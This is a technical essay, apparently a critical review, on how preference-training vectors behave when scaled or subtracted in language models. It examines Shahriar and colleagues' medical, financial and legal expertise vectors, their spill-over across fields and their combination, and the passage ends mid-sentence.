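The theory behind preference training suggests what λ should measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DPO too under its assumptions, looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the base model's, and β is the same constant as in the DPO loss. If π₀ is the base model's probability for a response y, r(y) is the reward and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the solution is

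π₁(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The trained model is thus the base model with each response reweighted according to its reward. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, asked what would have happened with a different β. Replacing β with β/λ multiplies the reward by λ, and they showed that the resulting model is a mixture of the two that already exist:

π_λ(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(λr(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y)^(1−λ) π₁(y)^λ

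Setting λ to 2 gives the model that training with half the penalty would ideally have produced. The IPO optimum has the same form, but uses a response's chance of winning a comparison instead of its reward.

For two responses a and b to the same prompt, the constants cancel and leave the log-odds:

log[π_λ(a)/π_λ(b)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + (λ/β)(r(a) − r(b))

This is a straight line in λ, and its slope is the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the odds of an expert answer over a generic one are 3 to 1 in the base model and 19 to 1 in the trained model. Training multiplied the odds by 19/3, or about 6.3, so each additional unit of λ should multiply them by the same factor. The last column of the table shows how often the model would give the expert answer if these were the only two options.

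| λ | Log-odds | Odds, expert to generic | Expert answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0.47 | 32% |
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 1.2 | 54% |
| 0 | 1.10 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.02 | 7.5 | 88% |
| 1 | 2.94 | 19 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 3.87 | 48 | 98% |
| 2 | 4.79 | 120 | 99% |

As the vector's strength increases, the log-odds rise linearly but the percentages level off. Going from a strength of 0 to 1 adds 20 percentage points, while going from 1 to 2 adds only 4, so a flattening percentage curve doesn't show that the vector has stopped working.

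The preference between these two answers reverses at about λ = −0.6. That point depends on the base model as well as the vector. If the base model had started at 30 to 1 and training had multiplied the odds by the same 6.3, the preference would reverse only at about −1.8. So even a perfect vector may fail to reverse a preference at −1 if the base model's preference was already strong. For the same reason, different questions reverse at different coefficients, so a gradual change in preference accuracy may mostly reflect how much the questions differ.

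At λ = −1 the formula defines reversal precisely, as the model that would ideally result from training on the opposite reward with the same β. But subtraction can damage a model's output even when λ multiplies the reward exactly, if training happened to suppress nonsense along with the rejected responses. Suppose a piece of gibberish has a probability of one in a million under the base model and one in a trillion under the trained one. Its weight at −1 is π₀²/π₁, which is 1. A sensible answer with a probability of 10% under both models has a weight of only 0.1, so the gibberish would be ten times as likely.

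A related problem arises for models that generate images. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture to diffusion models and assumes that λ lies between 0 and 1, because the mixture of two bell curves may not have a valid variance when λ is above 1. The variance can also be invalid when λ is below 0. For example, if the trained model's curve has half the variance of the base model's, the mixture is infinitely wide at λ = −1.

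Real training stops short of the optimum, so π₁ is never quite the base model reweighted by the intended reward. The log-odds of the mixture still form a straight line, since the algebra needs only two sets of probabilities. The slope then comes from log(π₁/π₀), which is the reward the model has in effect learned, up to a constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that response length predicts this learned reward better in weaker DPO models and in those that have moved less from the base model. Straight log-odds are no evidence that a model learned the intended preference specifically, because a model that had learned only to write more would also produce them.

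### Mixing outputs and mixing weights

Computing the mixture exactly would require summing over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead mix the models one token at a time, adding their logits (the raw scores each model gives to every possible next token) in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. This makes the log-odds between two next tokens exactly linear in λ. For whole responses it is an approximation, because the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 at every step. It also takes about twice the time and memory of running one model.

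To test the approximation, they retrained a summarisation model at several values of β and compared each version with the mixture at the matching λ, from 0.5 to 10. When Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixture and the retrained models had similar win rates, even at coefficients well above 1. They agreed less on human-labelled pairs of summaries, scored by mean log-probability as in Erdogan's experiment, and the gap grew as λ increased. Preference accuracy also relies on mean log-probabilities, so two models can write equally good text and still differ in preference accuracy.

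Very high coefficients caused trouble here too. When the model was asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding any, a λ of 2 reduced invented content in their example, but at 5 the model copied the list word for word and added stray fragments. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) also mixed logits, after using DPO to train a single extra layer. Some of its results for two models follow.

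| λ | Llama-3.1-8B: raw win rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: length-controlled (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 57.0 | 82.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.2 | 60.1 | 77.8 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 20.5 | 60.7 | 72.7 |
| 1.5 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 57.9 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 54.7 | 65.5 |

As λ rises from 1.5 to 2, the raw win rate still rises slightly, but the length-controlled win rate falls. Changing λ in these experiments doesn't change any weights, so curvature in the weights can't explain the fall. The learned reward probably predicts the judge's choices only roughly, with errors that grow as λ increases. This could also be true of ExPO, although Zheng and colleagues attribute its failures to the slope-only approximation breaking down.

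Side effects also do not always grow in proportion to the benefit. Liu and colleagues retrained Zephyr-7b with β doubled, which corresponds to λ = 0.5. TruthfulQA scores were 43.6% for the base model, 54.7% for the retrained model and 57.5% for the original trained model, so half the strength gave most of the gain. GSM8K scores, in the same order, were 36.5%, 30.0% and 12.7%, so most of the loss came between half and full strength. A smaller coefficient would therefore have been more specific in that model.

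Scaling an alignment vector mixes weights instead of logits. The two methods agree by construction at λ = 0 and λ = 1, but elsewhere weight scaling only approximates the logit mixture, because the second-order term makes logits change nonlinearly with the weights. Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Zephyr-7b, with λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. Mixing weights worked but scored worse on MT-Bench than mixing logits. The logit mixture was close to its best at λ = 1, and Zheng and colleagues selected 1.1 after a search on the same model, gaining only 0.04 on MT-Bench. Scores for contrastive vectors also peak near 1. In image classifiers, *BUMP* (2026) found that mixing two models' weights is not equivalent to mixing their logits, and that the resulting predictions stay substantially further from those of the two models' equal logit mixture.

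These comparisons used quality scores and classifier predictions. Measuring the log-odds between fixed pairs of responses would be a sharper test. The log-odds at λ = 0 and λ = 1 determine the line, which then predicts the log-odds at every other coefficient without further fitting. In the example above, the line predicts odds of 0.47 to 1 at λ = −1. Finding odds of 2 to 1 instead would mean that subtracting the vector does not act like reversing the reward. The test needs total log-probabilities, because averaging per token divides the mixture's normalising constant by each response's length, which bends the line when the lengths differ. Shahriar and colleagues' procedure already computes the averages at every coefficient, so multiplying each by the length of its response would give the totals.

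The closest existing measurement comes from reinforcement learning on maths and code problems with checkable answers. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the log-probabilities of tokens in fixed texts during training. Most rose or fell in nearly a straight line over the training steps (R² above 0.7), as did most of the weights. Within a sample layer, the second-order part of the change was small. If preference training behaves the same way, weight scaling should stay close to the ideal mixture over a useful range. Preference training may behave differently, because the weights moved much less linearly in supervised fine-tuning (R² mostly around 0.4), and Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to the noisy reward signal in reinforcement learning.

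Wang and colleagues also extrapolated both logits and weights. Extrapolating logits beat continued training by an average of 4.2% across four benchmarks. Extrapolating weights from the first 300 steps improved maths scores up to about step 900, or λ = 3, and then made them worse. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated direction, which grow with the coefficient.

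## Expert, generic and avoidant answers

Zheng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested only positive coefficients. Shahriar and colleagues also subtracted their vectors, and in their data each end of the preference dimension corresponds to a recognisable kind of answer. If subtraction reverses a preference for expertise, the model should start declining to answer, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in answer quality.

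### The questions and responses

The dataset has 38,241 questions: 13,000 medical, 12,374 financial and 12,867 legal. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote them all, each in the voice of an invented person. About half of these people came from PersonaHub, a public collection of such descriptions. Claude made up the rest, starting from five people and repeatedly inventing others related to them. One question comes from a retired coach with a stiff left knee, and another from a dental assistant who earns $38,000 a year and owes $15,000 in student loans. (The medical questions from the two sources add up to 12,000, not 13,000, so the total may be 1,000 too high.)

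Claude also wrote three responses to each question. For the avoidant response, it was instructed to give no information and recommend an expert. For the generic response, it had to stick to common knowledge and stress that seeing a professional is important. For the expert response, it had to assess the person's situation in detail and give specific, evidence-based recommendations. The three kinds of response therefore differ in several ways, including how much information they give, how specific they are and how strongly they recommend seeing a professional. A vector that changed only how strongly a model recommends seeing a professional might produce many of the same results.

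Shahriar and colleagues had two OpenAI models rate the correctness of 50 expert responses from each field, and the average ratings ranged from 8.6 to 9.7 out of 10. Three of the researchers also sorted the responses to 30 questions each into the three levels. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84. With three equally common levels, this means two annotators gave the same label about 89% of the time.

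The annotators recognised 99% of the avoidant responses, but they confused expert and generic responses 17% of the time, even though they saw all three responses to a question side by side. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the levels may form a continuous spectrum. Either way, avoidance is much easier to measure in this data than the difference between a generic answer and an expert one.

### Training and measurement

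Shahriar and colleagues trained all the weights of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 separately for each field. They trained on 80% of the questions for one pass, which took about 72 hours on A100 GPUs. They set the constant in the IPO loss to 0.1, which gives each pair a target gap of 5. The gap starts at zero for every pair, so training could still move the weights even where the base model already preferred expert responses.

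Preference accuracy starts from a score, the mean log-probability per token that the edited model M_λ gives to a ready-made response r, with T tokens, to a question q:

MLP(r, q, M_λ) = (1/T) Σ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁, M_λ)

The response with the highest score wins the question, and the preference accuracy for each kind of response is the share of questions it wins:

Pref. Acc(r) = (number of questions that r wins) / (number of questions)

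The word "accuracy" is a little misleading because no answer counts as correct. The three shares add up to 100%. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so the measure can't show how strongly the model favours one kind of response over another.

Dividing by T prevents short responses from scoring higher just because they have fewer tokens. If a 100-token refusal has an average log-probability of −1.0 per token and a 400-token expert answer averages −0.9, the expert answer scores higher. But its total is −360, compared with −100 for the refusal, so the model is far more likely to write that exact refusal than that exact expert answer. Comparing totals would also be misleading, because there are vastly more ways to write a long expert answer than a short refusal. Neither the average nor the total measures how often the model would refuse.

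Using the mean instead of the total can change the result a lot. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that a Zephyr model trained with DPO ranked the preferred response higher in 54% of pairs by the mean and 42% by the total. They doubt that rankings by the mean are meaningful in practice, because it is unclear how to generate text with probability proportional to such scores.

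Preference accuracy may also be very close to what the training optimised. Shahriar and colleagues don't name their software, but the IPO loss in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a common tool for this kind of training, averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. If they used something similar, a rise in expert preference accuracy above zero mostly confirms that training worked. A gap of 5 per token would also be a very large target, because it means multiplying the relative probability of a typical token by about 150. Training would probably never reach it and would keep changing the weights until the run ended, producing a long vector.

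The second measure is GPT-4's labels for a sample of the edited models' own answers. Shahriar and colleagues chose different models to write the data and to judge the answers because judges tend to favour their own output.

### Results in three fields

The comparison was with the unedited model, instructed in its prompt to answer at a given level. Each cell in the table gives the expert, generic and avoidant shares, in that order.

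| Field | Setting | Preference accuracy (%) | GPT-4 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Base model (λ = 0) | 75 / 25 / 0 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| | Prompt for expert | 78 / 22 / 0 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| | Prompt for generic | 69 / 31 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| | Prompt for avoidant | 60 / 25 / 15 | 15 / 55 / 30 |
| | λ = 0.5 | 95 / 0 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| | λ = −0.7 | 26 / 44 / 30 | 0 / 60 / 40 |
| | λ = −1.2 | 3 / 13 / 84 | 5 / 20 / 75 |
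| Financial | Base model (λ = 0) | 81 / 19 / 0 | 85 / 15 / 0 |
| | Prompt for expert | 84 / 16 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| | Prompt for generic | 57 / 43 / 0 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| | Prompt for avoidant | 35 / 49 / 16 | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| | λ = 0.3 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| | λ = −0.4 | 30 / 42 / 28 | 35 / 50 / 15 |
| | λ = −1.4 | 7 / 20 / 73 | 0 / 15 / 85 |
| Legal | Base model (λ = 0) | 78 / 22 / 0 | 85 / 15 / 0 |
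| | Prompt for expert | 79 / 21 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| | Prompt for generic | 59 / 41 / 0 | 65 / 35 / 0 |
| | Prompt for avoidant | 41 / 30 / 29 | 15 / 40 / 45 |
| | λ = 0.3 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| | λ = −0.7 | 23 / 39 / 38 | 0 / 65 / 35 |
| | λ = −1.4 | 0 / 20 / 80 | 0 / 5 / 95 |

In medicine, expert responses won 75% of the questions under the base model and 95% with half the vector added. With 0.7 times the vector subtracted, no kind of response won a majority, and with 1.2 times subtracted, avoidant responses won 84%. The financial and legal vectors had similar effects. In all three fields, subtracting enough of the vector raised the avoidant share from zero to at least 73%, and most of the answers the models wrote were also avoidant.

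Every GPT-4 share in the table is a multiple of 5%. Shahriar and colleagues don't state the sample size, but it was very likely 20 answers per row, since a sample of 40 would have produced some shares like 7.5%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formula for error bars badly understates the uncertainty in samples this small. When all 20 answers get the same label, the formula gives an error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100% in that case. It runs from 53% to 89% for 15 avoidant answers out of 20, as in medicine at −1.2, and from 39% to 78% for 12 generic answers out of 20, as at −0.7.

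Although these intervals are wide, the vector clearly produced avoidance better than the prompts did. If each row has 20 answers, 51 of the 60 answers across the three fields were avoidant with the vector subtracted, compared with 19 of 60 with the prompt. The vector's advantage was smaller for generic answers, 35 to 22, and in medicine the two methods differed by only two answers.

The comparison somewhat favours the vectors because Shahriar and colleagues could pick a coefficient for each field and each kind of answer from a sweep, but they report only one prompt for each. But the instructions were nearly as long as the questions, so prompting roughly doubled the computation needed to run the model.

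The two measures can also differ widely under prompting. When the model was told to avoid medical questions, preference accuracy still ranked the expert response highest for 60% of those questions, but GPT-4 classed only 15% of the model's own answers as expert. The instruction changed what the model wrote far more than it changed the ranking of the ready-made responses.

### A second model

The 2026 version adds a test on Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from Alibaba. Shahriar and colleagues print three coefficients beside each row of results, and their caption assigns each set of three to one field. This makes the medical coefficients 0.6, −0.4 and −1.4, the financial ones 0.5, −0.4 and −1.6, and the legal ones 0.5, −0.3 and −1.2. If each set were read across its row instead, the legal coefficient would be −1.4 in a row where 78% of the legal wins are expert.

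With Qwen, expert responses won 91% of medical questions, 74% of financial ones and 78% of legal ones at the positive coefficients. Avoidant responses won 68%, 68% and 77% at the most negative ones. The reversal therefore isn't specific to Mistral. However, Shahriar and colleagues don't report GPT-4 labels for Qwen's answers or its results at λ = 0, which are needed to tell whether 74% expert responses in finance was a gain over the base model.

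### Little room above zero

The example given for the hypothesis about negative coefficients assumes a base model that typically gives generic answers. The actual base model mostly gave expert answers, so in medicine the vector had room to gain 25 percentage points on preference accuracy and only 10 on GPT-4's labels.

In any single field, the rise in the number of answers GPT-4 labelled expert is too small to rule out chance. In medicine, the count went from 18 to 20. Across the three fields, it went from 52 out of 60 to 60 out of 60, which is unlikely to be luck but is still a small effect for a method meant to adjust expertise. Preference accuracy also can't show much about the shape of the curve. Shahriar and colleagues had predicted that proficiency would rise until λ = 1, but the expert share in medicine was near its ceiling by 0.3, so this measure could barely detect any further gain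 between 0.3 and 1.

One small result at positive strengths does not fit the expected order. With half the medical vector added, the share of generic answers fell from 25% to 0%, while the share of avoidant answers rose from 0% to 5%. Avoidant responses ranked last in the training data, so they should have declined before generic ones did. GPT-4 classified no answers at this setting as avoidant, which suggests that the tested model had not actually started to refuse.

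The same starting point makes the results at negative coefficients more impressive, because the vector had to overcome a clear preference for expert responses before it could produce avoidant ones. This took a coefficient beyond −1, and the log-odds example in the previous section shows why that may be necessary. A good further test would start from a base model that gives mostly generic answers, which could then shift towards either expert or avoidant ones.

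### Does subtraction produce generic answers?

At the coefficients in the table, generic responses never won half of the questions when a Mistral vector was tested in its own field. Their best share was 44%, and in law at −0.7 they led avoidant responses by only 39% to 38%. They won majorities in some tests on other fields, reaching 58% when the legal vector was subtracted on medical questions. For Qwen, the generic shares in each vector's own field were 40%, 50% and 52%. Mistral's medical vector produced shares of 26%, 44% and 30% in its own field, which is not far from a three-way tie, although Shahriar and colleagues describe this part of the range as generic behaviour. The model might have become nearly indifferent between the three responses, so that small chance differences in wording decided which one won.

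Different questions could also be switching at different coefficients. Suppose that the effect of the vector on the scores is linear and that it separates neighbouring levels equally, as the training targets do:

expert score − generic score = a + dλ

generic score − avoidant score = b + dλ

Here a and b are the leads in the base model, and d is how much adding the whole vector once increases each lead. The generic response wins only when λ is between −b/d and −a/d, which is possible only if b is larger than a.

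If d = 0.4, the generic response wins at strengths from −0.75 to −0.25 on a question with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. With the same d, on a question with a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the model switches directly from the expert response to the avoidant one at −0.5, and the generic response never wins. A mixture of such questions would give the three responses similar shares at a strength of −0.7, even if the model clearly preferred one response on almost every question. Generic responses might therefore never be the majority, even if the vector followed the preference dimension perfectly.

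At −0.7, GPT-4 labelled 60% of the medical answers and 65% of the legal answers generic, and none of them expert, although expert responses still won about a quarter of the questions on preference accuracy. Simple indifference wouldn't explain that. But GPT-4 would probably also label a vague or weakened answer generic, and even the human annotators often confused generic answers with expert ones. It would help if Shahriar and colleagues published the score differences alongside the winners, because near-indifference would show up as differences close to zero. They must already have calculated the scores to find the winners.

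### Refusals from a damaged model

Preference accuracy could also rise for avoidant responses because subtraction has damaged the model. An expert answer about migraines contains technical terms and details that take knowledge to predict, while a refusal is mostly stock phrases. As the model gets worse at everything, its scores for refusals might fall more slowly than its scores for expert answers, until refusals score higher.

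Refusals are generally predictable. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o were identical. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the first token of a model's reply to a harmful-looking prompt was more predictable when safety training included both a boilerplate refusal statement and a reason than when it included only the reason. Claude's avoidant responses were longer than bare refusals because its instructions set the number of paragraphs. Formulaic phrasing alone was not enough to win, since avoidant responses won no questions under the undamaged Mistral model.

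The average scores would distinguish damage from reversal. Suppose the base model's average scores for expert, generic and avoidant responses are −0.9, −1.0 and −1.3. After a true reversal, they might be −1.6, −1.3 and −0.8, so the avoidant response is more probable than before. After damage, they might be −3.5, −3.0 and −2.4, so all three responses are less probable than before, and the avoidant response's score has fallen the least. Preference accuracy would be the same in both cases.

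The size of the reversal is another reason to look for damage. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the pairs the model initially ranked wrongly had been corrected by the time validation loss was lowest. Subtracting 1.2 times the medical vector reduced the share of questions won by expert responses from 75% to 3%. The two experiments are not closely comparable, though, because Chen and colleagues used pairs from a standard dataset of human preferences, in which the two responses can be very similar, while a refusal and an expert answer are very different.

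Preference accuracy is also least reliable at large coefficients. Chen and colleagues found that a model's ranking of ready-made responses and the quality of its own text improved together while its weights were close to their starting values. As the weights moved further away, the rankings kept improving but the text got worse. One reason to expect such mismatches, given in *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that a ranking of fixed responses doesn't reflect how likely the model is to write either of them. At coefficients of −1.2 and −1.4, the edited weights are further from the base model than the trained expert model is, so the labels for the model's own answers matter most there.

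Those labels are the best evidence that damage to the models doesn't fully explain the results. Ilharco and colleagues found that a badly damaged model stops producing usable language, whereas GPT-4 classed 75% to 95% of the answers here as avoidant. However, GPT-4 had only three labels to choose from, so it would have had to give one of them to any incoherent answer, and "avoidant" would be a natural choice for text that gives no advice.

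The 2024 version of Shahriar and colleagues' paper includes a few sample answers that the 2026 version omits. The avoidant medical answer begins "I am not qualified medical professionals nor healthcare experts" and urges the user to consult a doctor. The financial one is a single long sentence about securities registration that soon loses coherence. Both are clearly refusals, but their English is worse than that of the base model's answers. Subtraction seems to have produced the intended behaviour but also done some damage to the model's writing.

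The amount of damage is unknown because neither version reports a measure of fluency or results for a random vector of the same length as the alignment vector. Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia articles, as Ilharco and colleagues did, would be an easy way to check fluency. If adding the random vector also made avoidant responses win, their wins would be little evidence about the alignment vector. If it left expert responses ahead, or made the text incoherent without producing refusals, the case for a real reversal would be much stronger.

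### Expertise or the sound of it

The samples from the expert end raise a separate doubt about whether the edited answers are better or only sound more expert. A 41-year-old accountant asks about worsening migraines with flashing lights and blind spots. The unedited model's suggestions include regular exercise and over-the-counter pain relievers. The edited model's answer recommends an electrocardiogram and an MRI scan, and lists "laser surgery or brain implants" as possible treatments if there is damage from an old head injury. This answer is more specific and confident than the unedited one and uses more medical vocabulary, but it isn't better medical advice. The expert financial answer similarly offers the dental assistant a way to pay off debts quickly "without sacrifices".

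Two examples can't show how common such answers are. The main results wouldn't reveal the problem even if it were widespread, because neither preference accuracy nor GPT-4's labels measure whether an answer is right. The correctness ratings covered the responses Claude wrote for the dataset, not those of the edited models. Claude also wrote the responses used to test preference accuracy, following the same instructions as for the training data, so a vector that captured only Claude's way of sounding like an expert would still have high preference accuracy.

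Shahriar and colleagues did not explore whether the vectors also capture noise, but they plan to try methods such as removing some of a vector's entries or splitting it into components. These could show whether a smaller part of the vector is enough to change the answers, but not whether that part carries expertise or only its style. Exam questions with known answers would test this more directly. As λ increases, the number of correct answers should rise if the vector carries expertise, and stay the same or fall if it carries only the style.

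## Other domains and the safety vector

A vector for medical expertise should change answers to medical questions but not answers about debt or tenancy. To test this, Shahriar and colleagues applied each of their three vectors to questions from the other two fields. They also measured the vectors' effects on two broader preferences, for helpful answers and for safe ones. In addition, they combined the three vectors in one model and built a separate vector for safety.

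### Spill-over between fields

The table gives Mistral's preference accuracy for each vector in each field. Each cell lists the percentages of questions won by expert, generic and avoidant responses, in that order.

| Vector and λ | Medical questions | Financial questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 / 25 / 0 | 81 / 19 / 0 | 78 / 22 / 0 |
| Medical, 0.5 | 95 / 0 / 5 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
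| Medical, −0.7 | 26 / 44 / 30 | 59 / 40 / 1 | 58 / 32 / 10 |
| Medical, −1.2 | 3 / 13 / 84 | 3 / 20 / 77 | 8 / 18 / 74 |
| Financial, 0.3 | 97 / 2 / 1 | 85 / 15 / 0 | 98 / 2 / 0 |
| Financial, −0.4 | 61 / 37 / 2 | 30 / 42 / 28 | 57 / 35 / 8 |
| Financial, −1.4 | 18 / 40 / 42 | 7 / 20 / 73 | 19 / 52 / 29 |
| Legal, 0.3 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Legal, −0.7 | 30 / 57 / 13 | 32 / 56 / 12 | 23 / 39 / 38 |
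| Legal, −1.4 | 20 / 58 / 22 | 13 / 50 / 37 | 0 / 20 / 80 |

Adding a vector had no more effect in its own field than in others. Adding the medical vector at half strength raised the expert share to 100% in finance and law, but only to 95% in medicine. The financial vector raised it by 22 points in medicine and 20 in law, but by only 4 in finance. The base model's expert share was already high, which left little room for differences, but those that appeared were the opposite of what a field-specific vector would produce.

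Subtraction is more informative because the expert share has more room to fall than to rise. At −0.7, the medical vector cut it to 26% in medicine but only to 59% in finance and 58% in law. At −1.2, the gap had almost disappeared. One explanation is that the vector has a somewhat weaker effect outside medicine. A large enough subtraction would then switch the responses to nearly every question in all three fields and hide the difference. The gap at −0.7 is also some evidence against general damage to the model, which should affect the three fields about equally. Damage could still explain much of the near-uniform result at −1.2.

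*Refusal Steering* (2025) found a similar trade-off when adding vectors to a model's activations. The model could refuse up to 72% of political prompts with a modest rise in refusals of other prompts, but pushing the rate towards 100% made it refuse most general prompts too.

At −0.7, the legal vector was less specific to its field than the medical vector. On medical questions, it cut the expert share to 30%, almost as far as the medical vector did. Doubling the subtraction to −1.4 raised the avoidant share from 38% to 80% on legal questions, but only from 13% to 22% on medical questions, where most winning responses stayed generic. The financial vector also reduced expert answers across fields but produced far more avoidance in its own field than in the others.

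The wording of the data may be one reason. The instruction for avoidant responses named the field, so Claude had to decline legal inquiries as such and recommend a legal expert. Subtracting the legal vector should make those phrases more probable, which would favor refusals that mention lawyers over those that mention doctors. But the instruction for the medical data also named its field, and the medical vector's refusals still spread almost completely.

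Dividing the average fall in expert share outside a vector's field by the fall inside it gives a rough measure of how much of the effect is shared across fields. This ratio is 34% for the financial vector at −0.4, 43% for the medical vector at −0.7, and between 78% and 103% in the other four cases. So most of these vectors' effect, at least at large negative coefficients, is not specific to a field.

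The shared part could be a general willingness to answer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) studied 11 directions in a model's activations that each produce refusals, and concluded that they mainly track the reason for refusing, not the topic. In Shahriar and colleagues' data, the reason in every field is that the model can't advise and the user should see a professional. If weights behave like activations in this respect, we would expect spill-over.

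But the shared part could also be Claude's style, which is common to all three datasets. Testing the vectors on history or cooking questions, with responses by another writer, would help separate the two explanations. The cosine similarities between the three vectors would also be informative and are easy to calculate, but neither version of the paper reports them.

Li and colleagues' theory also predicts spill-over, because the three tasks are aligned, meaning that getting better at one helps with the others. They treat spill-over as useful. In one of their coloured-digit experiments, a new task resembled the first task and contradicted the second. A model trained on the first task scored 88.1% on the new one, and a model trained on the second scored 45.1%. Adding 1.2 times the first vector and subtracting 0.6 times the second gave 91.7%, close to the 92.2% from training on the new task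 itself. The medical vector's gains in finance are a similar benefit, but the same overlap makes it hard to stop a model giving medical advice without affecting its financial advice.

### Effects on helpfulness and safety

For the two broader preferences, Shahriar and colleagues used pairs of responses from a public dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). The dataset's annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so the more helpful response in a pair can be the less safe one. The table shows how often the model gave the more helpful or the safer response the higher score. A model with no preference would do so 50% of the time.

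| Vector | λ | Helpful (%) | Safe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 58 |
| Medical | 0.5 | 66 | 58 |
| Medical | −0.7 | 58 | 57 |
| Medical | −1.2 | 49 | 57 |
| Financial | 0.3 | 59 | 57 |
| Financial | −0.4 | 57 | 59 |
| Financial | −1.4 | 51 | 55 |
| Legal | 0.3 | 59 | 53 |
| Legal | −0.7 | 53 | 56 |
| Legal | −1.4 | 51 | 49 |

Both versions of the paper report these numbers but summarise them differently. The 2024 version gives the range of change as ±18% for helpfulness and ±12% for safety, and the 2026 version gives ±11% and ±1%. The 11 matches the largest change in helpfulness, from 60% to 49%, and the 18 is probably the same change as a proportion of 60. The ±1% for safety fits only the medical vector. The financial vector lowered the safe share by up to 3 points, and the legal vector lowered it by 9, from 58% to 49%. Nine points is 16% of 58, so the 2024 version's ±12% is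 too small as a proportion.

Both versions conclude that the edits cause no significant regression in these general preferences. That seems right for the medical vector's effect on safety but too strong for the legal vector's.

A safe share of 49% is about what choosing at random would give, so it doesn't mean that the model came to prefer unsafe answers. Adding the legal vector also lowered the safe share, to 53%, so expertise and safety did not simply trade off. The cause may be damage to the model or some side effect of the legal data.

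The helpfulness results have a similar problem. Shahriar and colleagues say that adding the vectors makes the model more helpful because its guidance becomes more detailed, and that subtracting them makes it avoid answering, which people find unhelpful. But only the medical vector raised the helpful share, and at their most negative coefficients all three vectors left it within one percentage point of 50%. If the model had come to prefer unhelpful answers, we might expect the share to fall well below that. Testing a random vector of the same length would show whether any edit this large pushes the share towards 50%.

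### Combining the three vectors

The paper's second research question was whether the vectors can produce different behaviour in different fields at once. Its example is an insurance company that wants expert legal answers, generic financial ones and no medical ones. The edited model is

θ_new = θ_base + αθ_medical + βθ_financial + γθ_legal

A target assigns one of three kinds of response to each of three fields, so there are 27 possible targets. Shahriar and colleagues tried 21 values for each coefficient, or 9,261 models, and reached 22 of the targets. They counted a target as reached if the intended kind of response won more questions than either of the others in every field. They also required it to win more than 33% of the questions, but this adds almost nothing because the largest of three shares is always at least a third.

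The table shows the paper's four examples. Coefficients and shares are in the order medical, financial, legal. Each example is compared with a model trained specifically for its target on data from all three fields.

| Target | Coefficients | Share with vectors (%) | Share with joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidant, avoidant, expert | −1, −1, 0.6 | 46, 42, 78 | 100, 99, 98 |
| Avoidant, expert, expert | −1, 0.8, 0.6 | 43, 44, 80 | 100, 91, 94 |
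| Avoidant, expert, avoidant | −0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 57, 56, 36 | 100, 90, 90 |
| Expert, avoidant, expert | 0.2, −0.8, −0.2 | 88, 44, 87 | 99, 100, 97 |

The first row is the paper's best evidence that the vectors contain something specific to their fields. Legal answers stayed at their starting level of 78% expert, even though the coefficients summed to −1.4. If the vectors were interchangeable, only that sum would matter, and all three fields would have moved towards avoidance.

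However, the control is weak. In half of the twelve cells, the intended response won on fewer than half of the questions, while joint training never fell below 90%. With 9,261 models to choose from, some narrow leads are also probably luck, unless the researchers checked the chosen models on new questions. Each evaluation took about a minute, which is probably too short to score all of the roughly 2,500 test questions in each field.

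Shahriar and colleagues' method is about five times faster than joint training, counting the time needed to produce its three vectors. The vectors take about 72 hours each and the search took 155, for a total of 371 hours, while 27 joint training runs would take 1,944. They report that the method is 12 times faster because they count only the search.

The effects of the vectors also aren't additive. The edit in the second row added 0.8 times the financial vector and 0.6 times the legal one, and subtracted the medical one. Subtracting 0.4 times the financial vector had lowered the expert share in finance by 51 points, so adding twice that amount should have offset much of the medical vector's effect, and adding the legal vector should have helped too. But the expert share in finance fell from 81% to 44%.

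The last row departs from addition in the other direction. Subtracting 0.4 times the financial vector had lowered the expert share in law to 57%. Here, with twice as much subtracted and a little of the legal vector as well, it was 87%. (A wrong sign in the published coefficients might explain part of this.)

To measure such interactions, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, predicted the logits of a model with two vectors from models with one vector each:

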